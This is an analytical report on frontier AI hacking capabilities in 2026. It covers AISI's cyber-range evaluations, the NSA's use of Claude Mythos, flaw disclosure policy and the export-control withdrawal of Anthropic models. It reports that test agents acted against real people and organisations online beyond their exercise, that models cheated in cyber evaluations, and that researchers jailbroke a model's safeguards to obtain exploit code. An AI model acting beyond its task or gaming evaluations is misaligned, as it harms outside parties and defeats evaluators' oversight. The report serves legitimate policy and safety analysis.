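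To calculate a model's horizon, AISI first assigns a human completion time to every task in its suite of narrow exercises. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the model on all the tasks and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. AISI repeats this for the best models of each period and fits an exponential curve to their horizons to estimate the doubling time.

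In November 2025 AISI put the horizon's doubling time at eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months after looking at models since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason through a problem before answering. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold a year at the slower rate and about 5.9-fold at the faster one. At the slower rate, a horizon of 16 minutes would reach 45 minutes after one year and just over two hours after two. At the faster rate, it would reach about an hour and a half after one year and about nine hours after two.

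The faster rate doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold growth a year. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, measures time horizons for software engineering in general. AISI calculated from METR's results that these doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period. The two organisations used different tasks, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the acceleration was real.

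Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. On that trend, Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon would have grown to about 40 minutes by the time Anthropic announced Mythos. The comparison is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 was not necessarily the strongest hacking model of its day. But Mythos succeeded every time on all six of the suite's longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them.

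These results were too good for AISI to measure the models' full ability. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI cannot use the suite to tell whether a model's horizon is 15 hours or 150. The estimates for long tasks also depend on only those six exercises, which AISI had timed few humans on. AISI therefore left open whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

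AISI capped each attempt in the time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens so it could compare old and new models. Without the cap, the latest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do with more tokens and better tools. But they could overstate the danger to a real network, because the tasks cover only some of the skills an attack needs and none includes a defender.

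### Tests that reached real people

Testing models under permissive conditions caused an incident in July 2026, which AISI disclosed the following month in its *Incident Report*. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the AI agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations online. AISI identified 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

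The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the runs within about an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The agents had used the internet access AISI gave them to pursue the goal it had set, and had not escaped from their isolated environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way. AISI promised to control internet access more tightly and to introduce monitoring that could stop such actions as they happened.

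The incident also affects how much to trust the scores. A range measures hacking skill only if the model solves it by attacking the range. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may still be dangerous, perhaps more so. Cutting off internet access prevents some cheating, but also removes a resource that a real attacker would have.

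### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest range, Zero Energy. It worked with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security design. The range simulates the internal network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, the technical report AISI published on 1 December, the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a way through a network in which nobody has planted one.

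Success on The Last Ones meant finding a path that AISI knew was there, while success on Zero Energy meant finding one despite the builders' efforts to leave none. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a network divided into corporate, management and research sections. It had a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, software on each machine that looks for and blocks malicious activity.

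Each model started on a machine equipped with common security-testing tools. The machine had a connection to the network but no login details for the company's systems. AISI gave the model one objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, and no advice on how to reach it. Internet access stayed off throughout, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)

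AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested between 10 and 13 November, reached the objective in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 completed runs, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though according to Thesis9, AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

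| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the underlying success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 72–100% |
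| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

If a model succeeds in all of a dozen runs, its true success rate is very unlikely to be much below three-quarters, though it may still fail sometimes. At that rate, an attacker would usually not need a second attempt.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The most widely reported figures, 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50, come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Some coverage compared the model's five hours breaking into a network with the five months humans spent building one, as if they were the same task.

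How the models succeeded seems to have surprised AISI as much as the score. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

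However, AISI had misconfigured a router in the range, which let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The models had no login details, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the company. The result is strong evidence that they can move through a protected network and take control of it, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold separately in the next version of the range.

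### What the December result left open

The objection that AISI's networks were too weak mostly does not apply to Zero Energy. It had stronger controls than The Last Ones and no planted route, and specialists had reviewed its design. It was still easier than some real networks in a few respects. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect login secrets, because it worked badly on simulated machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so the models faced software at least two months out of date. Many real companies are further behind, though a careful company would not be.

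Zero Energy was a small network with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. Zorz quotes AISI as saying that a network without the cloud "is unusual today". A real company would give an attacker more ways in, including employees to deceive, but also more to search. AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy was than The Last Ones. It has not yet tried other companies' models on the range, so the results don't show that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google.

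The lack of active defenders is now the most important gap in the evidence. Unlike the April ranges, Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but it still lacked the incident response that AISI promised in April. No person or AI system watched for intrusions and responded to them. A security team would have had about 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. That might be plenty for a well-staffed company, but Ireland's health service failed to act on warning signs over eight weeks.

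Some evidence suggests that defenders would make a difference. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The newer model was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, scoring 100% on individual challenges against 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but hardly any better at evasion, scoring 52% against 51%. However, the comparison did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, and attackers may not need much stealth on networks that nobody monitors.

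AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the December test because it wanted to know what the models can do, and a refusal would not have shown this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are for the public. The 12 successes therefore do not show how often a criminal with an ordinary OpenAI account would succeed.

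OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, give some idea of how much the safeguards help. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A whole attack takes many steps, and a refusal at any of them could stop it. But an attacker who finds one reliable jailbreak can use it repeatedly, and in February AISI published an automated technique that produces such jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

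Safeguards also limit misuse only of the models that have them. In July, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If open models keep up that pace, within a year anyone who can afford the hardware will be able to run a model on their own computers that is roughly as capable as a closed model tested without safeguards today.

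AISI also thinks its results understate the models' abilities in some ways, since larger budgets, better scaffolds or a human guiding the agent could all improve performance. Thesis9 reports that AISI wants readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the models' skill in this network, but a defender could make real attacks go worse.

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published the results, writing that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

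### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates the dangerous abilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework. "Critical" is the highest level for cybersecurity, above "High". OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems in the real world without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

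OpenAI had rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High at most. In August 2026, while testing Astra, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. By the time it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

AISI believes its results support the rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Its evidence concerns the second of OpenAI's criteria. The models received only an objective and devised their own approach through original research, which fits the requirements of a general goal and a new strategy. It is harder to establish that they carried out the attack from beginning to end, because the setup error meant they did not have to break in from outside. The test provides little evidence on the first criterion, which involves a large number of real critical systems, because it simulated only one company.

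Evaluators could also disagree about what counts as a hardened target. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, and judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But it recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI described Zero Energy as hardened even though nobody was defending it. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than AISI's network. In that case, whether GPT-6 Astra is "Critical" depends partly on how much protection OpenAI's definition requires.

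OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its Critical rating, which describes what a model could do without safeguards. The company told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. A version that refuses fewer requests is available only to approved security users, under monitoring, through a programme called Daybreak. AISI's test supports OpenAI's judgement that the model needs these protections, but it does not show whether they work, because AISI had switched them off.

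## The NSA's test and use of Mythos

By June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) had run Claude Mythos against classified American networks. The agency has published nothing about the test, so the public knows only what a senator and a few anonymous officials have said. In June the Financial Times reported that the agency was using the model for offensive operations, with help from Anthropic's engineers. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had already declared Anthropic a security risk.

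### Two accounts of the classified test

Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described the test at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. He said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as his source.

On 23 June a US official, speaking anonymously, gave the Associated Press a more limited account, which appears in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

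| | Warner, 11 June | US official, 23 June |
|---|---|---|
| Stated basis | Remark by General Rudd | None given |
| What Mythos did | Broke into systems | Identified certain vulnerabilities |
| Extent | "Almost all" classified systems | Some highly sensitive systems, with no number |
| Time | Hours | Hours to find flaws, which doesn't mean it could exploit them that fast |
| Setting | Not described | A test by intelligence agencies and Anthropic, through Project Glasswing |

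The Economist quoted Warner's remark, but its defence editor, Shashank Joshi, later wrote on X that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd. The official described the work as red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Joshi thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and he regretted quoting Warner without caveats. By then, social media users had cited the remark as proof that the NSA had been breached, but no breach occurred, as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains.

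Both accounts could be true if human testers used the flaws Mythos found to break into the systems with their own tools. Rudd could then have said that the exercise got into most of them, and the official could still be right that the model only identified vulnerabilities. Neither Warner nor the official is a neutral source. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of new models, which a frightening example would support, and the official had a reason to play down weaknesses in secret networks. The official's version is safer to rely on because it claims less, but it rests on a single unnamed person, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*.

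### What the test can prove

Nobody has said publicly what access the testers gave the model. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a foreign attacker first has to get inside, perhaps through an employee or a tampered device. If the NSA started Mythos on a machine within the network, or gave it source code and system plans, the test skipped that step. AISI disclosed a similar limitation in its Zero Energy result.

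It is also unclear how severe the flaws are and how much the human testers helped, for example by telling the model where to look. Anthropic found in its own checks that Mythos tends to overrate severity. Even a serious flaw may be hard to exploit if other defences block the attack.

The speed, the most striking detail, means little without a comparison, and only a controlled trial could show how much Mythos added. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office described a test in which two people took one hour to get into an American weapon system and one day to take full control of it. Human testers can therefore also break into sensitive military systems within hours, at least when those systems are poorly protected. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) notes that old and custom-built systems are hard to modernise.

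If the official's account is accurate, the test shows that Mythos can quickly find real flaws in important systems outside the laboratory. That is a good reason to look for such flaws and to divide networks into isolated sections. The test doesn't show that a foreign government with Mythos could read American secrets.

### A supplier under a ban

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over contract terms, not Mythos's hacking skill, and began before the company announced the model. In early 2026 the two were negotiating a $200 million contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", while the company insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. At the time, Anthropic was the only company supplying the Pentagon with AI for classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz,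 2026).

In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology and, PBS reported, threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the phase-out. In early March the administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for companies or products that could threaten the security of sensitive data. It rarely applies the label to American companies. Anthropic sued, arguing that the decision violated its free speech rights, and by early June two courts had issued contradictory rulings.

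The NSA used Mythos despite Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the agency had access, citing two sources, one of whom said its use was spreading within the Defense Department. The government was telling a court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security while its main eavesdropping agency adopted the most powerful of them. Ten days later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk but called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to DW.

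The NSA may also have had a practical reason to want Mythos. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report, intelligence agencies did not have enough of the newest Nvidia chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Mythos also ran on older chips. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles reportedly approved the supply herself. The contract then being finalised barred the model from processing Americans' data, which addressed Anthropic's worry about domestic surveillance. As reported, the clause would not prevent the NSA from using Mythos against foreign networks.

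### The reported offensive use

In early June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. Two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to guide its use of the technology and customise models for particular applications. The newspaper could not establish whether the engineers were helping with active operations.

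One source said that Mythos would be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran, but did not claim that the NSA had used it there. Later coverage was less definite about the offensive use. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says that the NSA started with its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and had begun exploring offensive uses. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) noted that neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement. The follow-up in Tom's Hardware carried no denial from either, but intelligence agencies seldom comment on such reports, so their silence is weak evidence.

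"Offensive" can also describe very different activities. The NSA breaks into foreign networks mainly to collect intelligence, while Cyber Command can disrupt or destroy an enemy's systems. A model might find a flaw in software that Iran uses, write the exploit, or run the whole operation. The Financial Times report is decent evidence that the NSA was at least preparing for some of these uses, but it doesn't show that Mythos had been used in an attack.

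Other evidence makes the report plausible. In the Pentagon's written testimony to a House committee in April, Sutton (2026) called for putting frontier AI "into the hands of our cyber warriors". The United States was at war with Iran, and Senator Jack Reed said at a hearing that Cyber Command was "deeply engaged" in the conflict (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Cyber Command was also building systems that could switch between models from any supplier (Axios, *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026), so its plans didn't depend on Anthropic.

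In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of export controls on Anthropic's newest models. The official who spoke to Joshi said that the agency's red teams had lost Mythos too, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. If that account is right, the loss hurt the defensive work first.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When an American agency finds a flaw in widely used software, it can either tell the maker, who can then protect everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The government makes that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests in the outcome.

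Keeping a flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA exploited one in Microsoft Windows for years before an unidentified group published the agency's exploit in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the exploit to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals across England. The White House published a charter for the process that November.

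Under the charter, an agency submits any newly discovered, non-public flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and those with an interest have five more to agree or object. If discussion doesn't settle an objection, the matter goes to a review board of ten departments and agencies, including the CIA and the departments of Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security. The board votes if it cannot reach consensus. If it decides to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

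The board asks how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do and whether the maker can fix it. It weighs those answers against the flaw's value for intelligence or military operations, and considers how it would affect relations with companies and other countries if they learned the government had kept the flaw secret.

Some findings from the classified test may never have reached this process. The charter excludes badly configured systems, and a flaw in software that only the government uses affects nobody else. But classified networks also run commercial products, and flaws in those products expose hospitals and banks as well as intelligence agencies.

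### Hundreds of flaws at once

The process is suited to handling small numbers of serious flaws. In its first public count, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had reported more than 5,000 to open-source maintainers.

If a model found 300 flaws in commercial products in a month, and one analyst from each of the ten board members needed a day to assess each flaw, the reviews would take 3,000 person-days, or about a year's work for 13 people. Another 300 flaws might arrive the next month. The agencies could have a model sort the flaws, but they would then be relying on its judgments of severity, including the wrong ones. Reviewing flaws one at a time could also miss dangerous combinations, since Mythos can chain several flaws into one attack. Three hundred flaws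 make 44,850 possible pairs, although most would involve unrelated products.

A large supply of flaws also affects whether any one of them is worth keeping secret, which depends partly on nobody else finding it. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated from a collection of zero-day exploits that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. At that rate, an agency that kept 200 flaws secret would expect others to find about 11 of them in the first year. If similar models became common and the rate rose to 40%, others would find 80, and the government would have known about each one and left its own citizens exposed. The real rate is uncertain because repeated searches of the same code, such as Mythos's runs over OpenBSD, turn up different flaws.

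An intelligence agency also needs only a few ways into a given product. The two-hundredth flaw adds little but still endangers everyone who uses the software, so the case for disclosure is stronger when the agency has a large supply. The agency could reply that its targets will also use AI to find and fix flaws, so each exploit will stop working sooner and it will need more in reserve. That is a reason to keep some spares for products that important targets use, but hardly to keep hundreds.

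Disclosing every flaw immediately also has drawbacks, because it would lengthen the repair backlog and give attackers more published fixes to study. The government could disclose the most dangerous flaws first and the others as maintainers became able to handle them. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an undisclosed flaw was only awaiting release or the NSA was using it in the meantime.

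### Why assurances are hard to believe

The NSA does the same work to find flaws in Microsoft's software whether it then warns Microsoft or uses them to break into a foreign ministry. It makes that choice afterwards, in secret, so when it says a test is defensive, other governments must trust an intention they cannot inspect. China, which later objected to Mythos, had little reason to trust it.

The way the US government has organised this work adds to the difficulty. Rudd commands both the agency that protects classified networks and the force that attacks foreign ones. *Senate Hearing 119-280* records senators discussing this arrangement before his confirmation. In April, the NSA had Mythos while CISA, the civilian agency that helps American organisations defend themselves, did not. This may have been a bureaucratic accident, but it looked as though the government had put spying ahead of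 defence.

An executive order of 2 June told the NSA and two civilian bodies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The letter also mentioned reports that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing its test results. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, complained that a developer can refuse to hand over its model but cannot contest the NSA's label for it, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

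In August officials told leading developers that the government would check whether new models could break into classified American systems (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said he wanted access to "all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026). The government wants to keep models that do well on such a test from its enemies, but the NSA would also find them useful.

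Disclosing flaws would be more convincing than any statement of intent. If the NSA tells Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, the fix protects Chinese offices as well as American ones, and the agency loses a way into both. But disclosure does not reveal how many flaws the agency has kept. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review, but it did not say whether it had used them before disclosing them. An independent auditor could check both points for Congress, though a foreign government would still have to trust the auditor.

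Britain separates the testing and use of models more clearly than the United States does. AISI is outside the intelligence agencies and publishes many of its results, which lets foreign experts criticise its methods. But Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts obtained Mythos through AISI.

Supporters of offensive use consider the loss of trust acceptable. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One (2026). A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that adversaries were probably building their own offensive AI. This may well be true, but Chinese officials can reason the same way when they read that Anthropic's engineers work inside the NSA. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side arms itself because it cannot be sure what the other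 intends, and so gives the other a reason to do the same.

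## The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Within hours of this notice, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The United States had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Ten days before the notice, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of such models.

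### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology leaders, including his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

The order Trump did sign, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers choose whether the government tests their strongest models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to design a classified test and a voluntary framework for using it. The NSA's director decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify because it could help someone make a biological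 weapon. The Commerce Department, which runs the testing centre CAISI, has only a consulting role.

Under the order's text, participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". They also help the government choose the trusted partners who will get the model early, for example to protect critical infrastructure. The law firm King & Spalding instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release, which normally happens later. Because the order's text refers to release to partners, the framework could cover a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never planned to offer to the public.

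The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate their searches for software flaws and decide which fixes to distribute first. This is a sensible response to the backlog of unrepaired flaws that Mythos Preview had created. Other provisions are meant to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

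Trump added that nothing in the section on testing authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had "little appetite to regulate" the industry. But the disclaimer applies only to the testing section, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already hold by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

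### The directive of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around these safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

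Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required the company, "until further notice", to have a licence to export either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text quoted by News Times (2026). Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

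Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce regularly sends them to makers of chips and chip-making equipment to stop sales to specific Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, whereas Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners worldwide.

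Rozenshtein could only infer the legal basis until the letter leaked soon afterwards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

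Export law can also apply to people who never leave the United States. If an employer in San Francisco shows the design of a controlled device to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". The rule exempts citizens and permanent residents but covers most other foreigners, so the directive also barred some Anthropic employees from using the company's models. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

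Under the directive, Americans could have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An account's location doesn't reveal its owner's citizenship. To comply immediately, the company had to disable both models for everyone.

### Whether using a model is an export

The deemed-export rule applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner. A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model and would let someone else run it. Lutnick had restricted access to the running model, which fits export law badly, although the weights fit it fairly well.

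Commerce's own opinions count against him. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export, as Mayer Brown notes, and those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. If a Chinese company can copy some of Fable's abilities by asking it millions of questions, then access does transfer technology, though slowly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak because the same rules exempt the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

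Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. Export law already covers some hacking tools, so an individual answer that helps someone build such a tool might count as controlled technology. Commerce could then require Anthropic to block dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they worked.

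The directive's geographical scope is also hard to defend. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the directive applied equally to a Canadian paralegal. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law sets out for identifying emerging technologies. A month later, after Commerce had lifted the controls, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, had told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one.

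### How Anthropic restored access

Commerce eased the directive in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption covered an attached list of organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure in the United States. It also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

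Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. The public has only Anthropic's word that CAISI agreed both versions were extraordinarily strong, but if CAISI did agree, it is hard to see why the jailbreak called for a worldwide recall.

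Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release future ones. Cybersecurity News reported that Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

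### The case for restricting the models

The withdrawal is justified only if the models' hacking ability is dangerous, adversaries cannot get the same ability elsewhere, and the withdrawal hurts those adversaries more than it hurts defenders. If any of these conditions is false, the withdrawal does no good or does more harm than good.

On 14 June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives published a letter asking the government to lift the directive. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter, which had nearly 150 signatories two days later. The signatories called the models "not uniquely good" at the tasks that worried the government, and warned that the ban could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

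There is clear evidence that the underlying model, Mythos 5, is dangerous. Anthropic says it finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It also accounted for most of the actions against real targets in AISI's July incident. But the public had Fable 5, and how dangerous that model is depends on what its safeguards let through.

Amazon's researchers got rather little past the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read their report. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by thezvi, quotes her explanation that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws themselves. Finding such flaws is routine work for defenders. Nothing published about the report supports Sacks's claim that the jailbreak enabled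 the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Officials could still reasonably worry that a filter with one flaw has others. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the directive as the cautious response to that risk, since the government can stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. That would justify a pause of a few days while experts read the report. It is a weaker reason for keeping the model off for nearly three weeks, and it would apply to every other frontier model too, because no developer can rule out jailbreaks.

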